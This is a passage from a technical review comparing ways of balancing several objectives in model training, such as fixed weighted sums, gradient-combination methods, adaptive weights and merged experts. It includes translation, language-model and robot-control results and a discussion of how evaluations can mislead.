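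The researchers supplied the weights in these tests, so the results show whether the model follows requested weights, not whether the network chooses good ones. In the ablation, weights taken directly from the reward scores did worse than random weights, and the full method did better than both. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence against static weights. Another likely reason for the result is that random weights cover the whole range of trade-offs, while reward-derived weights stay close to what the model already does. If so, the network helps by providing varied training examples rather than by choosing good weights.

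### Are fixed weights unfair to difficult objectives?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues, who developed MGDA-Decoupled, argue that fixed weights are procedurally unfair. With equal weights, training makes more progress on objectives that are easy to optimise, well represented in the data or close to what the model already does, so a developer who intended equal treatment doesn't get it. If a minority cares most about a difficult objective, the model serves its members less well. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes a similar argument about groups of raters, based on a controlled experiment with fixed clusters.

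The reply is that equal progress is also a value judgement. An objective may be difficult because the reward is noisy or because the model is already close to its limit, and neither is a reason to give up more progress on the others. The result also depends on how the developer divides the objectives, since honesty and truthfulness count twice if they are treated as separate objectives but only once if they are merged. And fairness is owed to people, so the argument applies only if neglecting an objective harms someone. Vári-Kakas and colleagues call equal weights a "neutral baseline" for their data, but accept that safety may need to come first in some applications.

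They also separate moving closer to the Pareto front from choosing a point on it, two tasks that automatic weighting tends to combine. Measurements from training can guide the first task, because a model that is better on every objective is better under any positive weights, but they can't settle the second. When Lu and colleagues trained Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and their adaptive weights helped little. They leave open how to decide which objective should take priority in such cases.

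## Does separating objectives beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

Adaptive weights and separate gradients are worth using only if a developer couldn't get an equally good model by trying a few fixed weight vectors. Two groups tested this in 2022 in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as translating into French and into Chinese. They found that the reported advantages of separate-gradient methods mostly disappeared once the weighted sum was properly trained and tuned.

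### The evidence from multi-task learning

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) compared the plain sum of the task losses with five specialised methods, including MGDA and PCGrad. They gave the sum ordinary protection against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also chose each model on validation data and scored it on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation scores. On Multi-MNIST, a simple benchmark with two image-recognition tasks, the 95% confidence intervals over ten runs overlapped for all the methods. Across their supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks, no specialised method consistently beat the sum.

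Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, and set the weights by varying French's share of the training batch from 10% to 90%. They gave every method the same batch size and number of steps, and tuned the learning rate for each one. With Chinese or German as the second language, MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all reached trade-offs on the same front as the fixed weights. In most runs, the weights these methods implicitly assigned to the two languages hardly changed during training.

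The two groups explain their results differently. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do. Xin and colleagues think the methods only reach different points on the same front, and their test with Romanian supports this explanation. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, so overfitting was a serious risk. The same fixed weights, about 0.3 and 0.7, gave the best test results on both languages, while the specialised methods ended near equal weights and did significantly worse.

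Computing separate gradients also slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained on the weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second. The larger networks also improved the whole front, so a developer with spare computing time would have done better to enlarge the model than to separate the gradients.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach

If all the losses are convex, no algorithm can beat a weighted sum with the right weights and enough training. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) argues theoretically that weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front.

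A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how this can happen. Suppose its two losses are

$$L_1=1-e^{-(\theta-1)^2},\qquad L_2=1-e^{-(\theta+1)^2}$$

Every value of $\theta$ from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, because moving towards 1 lowers the first loss and raises the second. At $\theta=0$, both losses are 0.63, so the weighted loss is also 0.63 for any weights that add up to 1. At either end, one loss is 0 and the other is 0.98, so at least one end always has a weighted loss of 0.49 or less, and so no choice of weights selects the balanced model at $\theta=0$.

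MGDA can stay at a balanced model. If training starts at $\theta=0.1$, the two gradients point in opposite directions and MGDA stops there, while training on equal weights moves to a point near $\theta=1$. But if MGDA starts at $\theta=3$, it stops at $\theta=1$, one of the extremes. The example therefore shows that a weighted sum can fail to find a balanced model, but not that a gradient method like MGDA will reliably find one.

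For policies, the convexity argument rules out such gaps if the model can represent any mixture of two policies. A network of limited size may not be able to, so gaps could still occur in practice. Xin and colleagues looked for them in translation and saw no sign that the specialised methods achieved trade-offs beyond the weighted sum's front.

### Why preference training may be different

French and Chinese compete only for the network's capacity, so a large enough network could translate well into both. But the same answer can be both helpful and harmful, and a larger network doesn't remove that conflict. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore more likely to persist, although this alone doesn't show that fixed weights would handle it badly.

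The training data differ too. A translation model learns from fixed examples, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs, so the objectives' weights early in training affect which outputs it learns from later. Two runs with the same average weights can produce different results, as happened when Lu and Jiang compared their adaptive method, COVER, with a run that used COVER's average weights throughout. They argue that existing theory doesn't explain the interference they observed, because it was built for supervised learning or relies on assumptions such as convexity.

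DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, as supervised learning does on a fixed dataset. The 2022 results therefore apply most directly to methods that combine the gradients of DPO losses, such as RACO and MGDA-Decoupled. They apply less to GDPO, whose effective weights change from prompt to prompt, so no single weight vector can reproduce its updates.

### Direct tests on generative models

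Few comparisons on language models or image generators tune the weights, the learning rate and the KL strength equally for both approaches. The closest is an instruction-following test by Lu and Jiang, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several gradient-based methods and with several fixed weight vectors. The table lists the weights in the same order as its columns, and the results are averages over three runs.

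| Method | Helpfulness | Following constraints | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed weights (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Fixed weights (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |

Compared with equal weights, MGDA seems to produce a very different trade-off, with far higher helpfulness and worse constraint following. But fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 give almost the same helpfulness and conciseness, and score 0.07 better on constraint following. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in translation. As in the other tests, conciseness is only roughly comparable between runs.

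A second result shows that COVER's advantage over the weighted sum can depend on the training algorithm. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, the equally weighted sum lost 0.20 of its peak accuracy under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping, while COVER lost 0.04 and reached 0.65. When Lu and Jiang repeated the test with GRPO, the weighted sum no longer declined, and both methods reached about 0.62. A researcher who had tried only REINFORCE would not have seen that changing the algorithm also prevents the decline.

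Equal KL strength is harder to arrange than it looks. Lee and colleagues compare an expert trained on reward $m$ alone, with KL strength $\beta_{\text{expert}}$, and a single model trained on many weight vectors, with KL strength $\beta$. A single model that ignores the weights it receives in effect trains on their averages, $\mu_m$ for reward $m$. The reward then has the same strength in both models only if

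$$\beta=\mu_m\,\beta_{\text{expert}}$$

With two objectives and symmetric weights, the single model needs half the expert's $\beta$. Using the same $\beta$ for both effectively penalizes the single model more. The formula is exact only for a model that ignores its weights, so it is a starting point for tuning. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they lowered $\beta$ this way, but they also raised the limit on how far the model could move from the reference.

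The MAESTRO experiments controlled for learning rate more carefully than most. MAESTRO and Bone Soups, its strongest competitor, were each run at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better Pareto front at each. But the separate weighted-sum runs, the comparison that matters most here, appear only in plots, not in the tables averaged over five seeds.

Other comparisons are only partly controlled. RACO's weighted-sum baseline used the same losses and weights as RACO, but RACO also had a correction radius to tune. Liu and colleagues varied the length weight for both GRPO and GDPO, but on only one task. In ParetoSlider, combining the objectives late made the weights easier to use but did not clearly produce better models.

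### Robot control and the amount of conflict

If separating objectives helps by resolving conflict between them, it should help more when they conflict more. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated robots. A robot's reward is usually the sum of task terms, such as one for moving forward, and penalties that keep its movements realistic, such as one for excessive force. Plain PPO trains on this sum.

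GCR-PPO estimates the expected reward for each term separately and computes a gradient for each. It then applies PCGrad with priorities. When a task gradient conflicts with a penalty gradient, it removes the opposing part from the penalty gradient only. It scales all the advantages by one common factor, so unlike GDPO, it preserves the relative sizes of the terms.

Munn and colleagues report an average gain of 9.5% over plain PPO, measured as the difference between the two scores divided by their average. The table groups the 13 standard tasks by how many pairs of reward terms had conflicting gradients, on average, during training.

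| Conflicting pairs | Number of tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 | −0.7% |
| 0.9 to 2.5 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3.1 to 4.6 | 3 | 8.9% |
| 30.7 | 1 | 34.2% |

GCR-PPO brought no benefit where conflict was low, and the rank correlation between conflict and gain across the 13 tasks was 0.74. Both methods were scored on the total reward, which plain PPO is trained to maximise, so the gains can't come from choosing a different trade-off. Plain PPO sometimes failed to reach the highest total it could have, even though it was trained on that total.

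However, the 9.5% average gain is a poor guide to what a developer should expect. It includes two custom sets of tasks in which humanoid robots had to run or throw in a particular style, and the gain on the running set was 79.7%. Without them, the average is 4.6%, and two of the remaining tasks account for almost nine-tenths of that. The median gain over all 15 entries is 1.1%.

The link between conflict and gain is also less certain than the correlation suggests. Tasks with more reward terms can have more conflicting pairs, so the gains may follow the complexity of the reward as much as the conflict in it. The task with 30.7 conflicting pairs, for example, must have at least nine reward terms, because eight form only 28 pairs. The running tasks had 4.1 conflicting pairs on average, slightly fewer than a cube-turning task that gained only 4.1%. Within each custom set, Munn and colleagues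 found no significant relation between conflict and gain. They attribute this to combinations of goals that no robot could meet.

Their tuning was fairer than usual, because they tuned the entropy coefficient, which controls how much a robot explores, separately for each method and task, and kept the other settings at defaults that suit PPO. But they did not try other weights for plain PPO. GCR-PPO uses information about which reward terms are penalties, and a developer could use the same information with plain PPO by training with smaller penalties and scoring the results with the original total.

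The priorities made no difference on the standard tasks, where PCGrad without them gained 4.8%. On the custom tasks, removing the priorities reduced the gain on running to 30.5% and made throwing 65.0% worse than with plain PPO. Resolving the conflicts also lengthened each training iteration by up to 54%.

### How the usual evaluations can mislead

Many papers score a model with the same reward models that trained it. A method that exploits flaws in those reward models more thoroughly will then seem to have a better front, even if its outputs are worse. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers on HH-RLHF with new reward models, the half of every method's front that weighted harmlessness heavily got worse on both objectives, because the original scorer had rewarded needless refusals.

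Two methods with the same front can appear to differ when each is sampled at only five weight settings. Suppose the scores on two objectives always add up to 10. One method's five models score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the first objective, and another's score 1, 1.5, 2, 8.5 and 9. With a reference point of (0, 0), their hypervolumes are 41 and 27.5. The second method's models look worse, although it needs only different weights to match the first. Evenly spaced weights don't solve this, because they often produce very unevenly spaced points.

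A method can also come out ahead only because the methods were scored at a single weighting. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the evaluation, but lost to both at equal weights. In both cases, fixed weights chosen for the evaluation did at least as well as all three.

An apparent improvement can be due to luck when each method is run only once. In a test by Lu and Jiang with a 7-billion-parameter model, the equally weighted sum's final accuracy averaged 0.30 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so one run of each method could have produced almost any ranking.

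Error bars over random seeds don't include the variation that comes from tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates and found that the best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as between seeds. Trying more settings also tends to raise the best result. If results are normally distributed across settings, the best of nine is on average 0.64 standard deviations above the best of three. A new method tuned with nine attempts will therefore tend to beat an equally good baseline tuned with three.

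Changing only the reference point can reverse a hypervolume ranking. Suppose method P produces one balanced model with scores of (6, 6), and method Q produces two specialised models with scores of (9, 2) and (2, 9).

| Reference point | Hypervolume of P | Hypervolume of Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $6\times6=36$ | $9\times2+2\times7=32$ | P |
| (−2, −2) | $8\times8=64$ | $11\times4+4\times7=72$ | Q |

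If the reference point is $(-t,-t)$, the two areas are $(6+t)^2$ and $(2+t)(16+t)$, so Q ranks above P when $t$ exceeds two-thirds. A distant reference point favours methods with extreme models. Researchers often place the point just below the worst score of any method in the comparison, so adding a very poor third method can change which of the first two ranks higher. Reporting the ranking for several reference points would show this dependence.

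Most of the experiments also use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In a small model, a shortage of capacity can look like a conflict between objectives, so a method may get credit for solving a problem that a larger model wouldn't have. Settings that work on a small model may not work on a larger one either. COVER's highest target for the accuracy covariance worked best at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion, accuracy fell most with that target over the first 210 steps, and only the lowest target reliably reduced the fall.

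Tests with two or three objectives can make a method look safer than it is. For example, PCGrad's guarantee holds for two objectives but not for three. Such tests could also miss a benefit, since the largest gain on a standard robot task came with at least nine reward terms.

### The families of method compared

For each family, the last column gives the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of separating the objectives. Compute is relative to one training run on a weighted sum.

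| Family | Where it separates the objectives | Extra cost | Can the trade-off change after training? | Best controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | Advantages | Almost none | No | Normalising before adding instead of after raised peak accuracy on school mathematics from 69.4% to 73.0%, with one run each |
| Gradient combination (MGDA, RACO) | Gradients | Memory for one gradient per objective, and often extra backward passes | No | RACO had better fronts than a weighted sum of the same losses, but had an extra setting to tune |
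| Adaptive weights (COVER) | Weights during training | Very little for COVER, but separate gradients for some other methods | No | COVER followed constraints better than its average weights held fixed (0.714 against 0.676), but was less helpful |
| Methods for conflicting labels (MODPO, MCDPO, MAH-DPO) | Losses, inputs or output layers | Extra reward models or layers | With MCDPO and MAH-DPO | Trained only on conflicting image pairs, MCDPO averaged 77% and DPO 59%, partly because of MCDPO's extra layers |
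| Constraints and gates | Thresholds | Little computation, but someone must choose the thresholds | Only by training again | In route planning, constraints scored 0.774 and tuned fixed weights 0.623 |
| Staged training | Order of training | Depends on the number and length of the stages | By repeating the later stages | Developers' reports, without controlled comparisons |
| Merged experts (Rewarded Soups, MapReduce LoRA) | Parameters | One run per objective, or several short ones | Yes, though less freely after repeated merging | MapReduce LoRA beat joint training on one image reward and was slightly behind on two |
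| Mixed outputs (multi-objective decoding, Diffusion Blend) | Output distributions | One run per objective, and usually one pass per expert during generation | Yes | Diffusion Blend matched retraining at equal weights and was slightly behind at 0.2 and 0.8 |
| One model that takes weights as input (MAESTRO, ParetoSlider) | Model input | About none for MAESTRO | Yes | In plots, MAESTRO matched or exceeded 11 separate weighted-sum runs, using 9 GPU hours instead of 102 |
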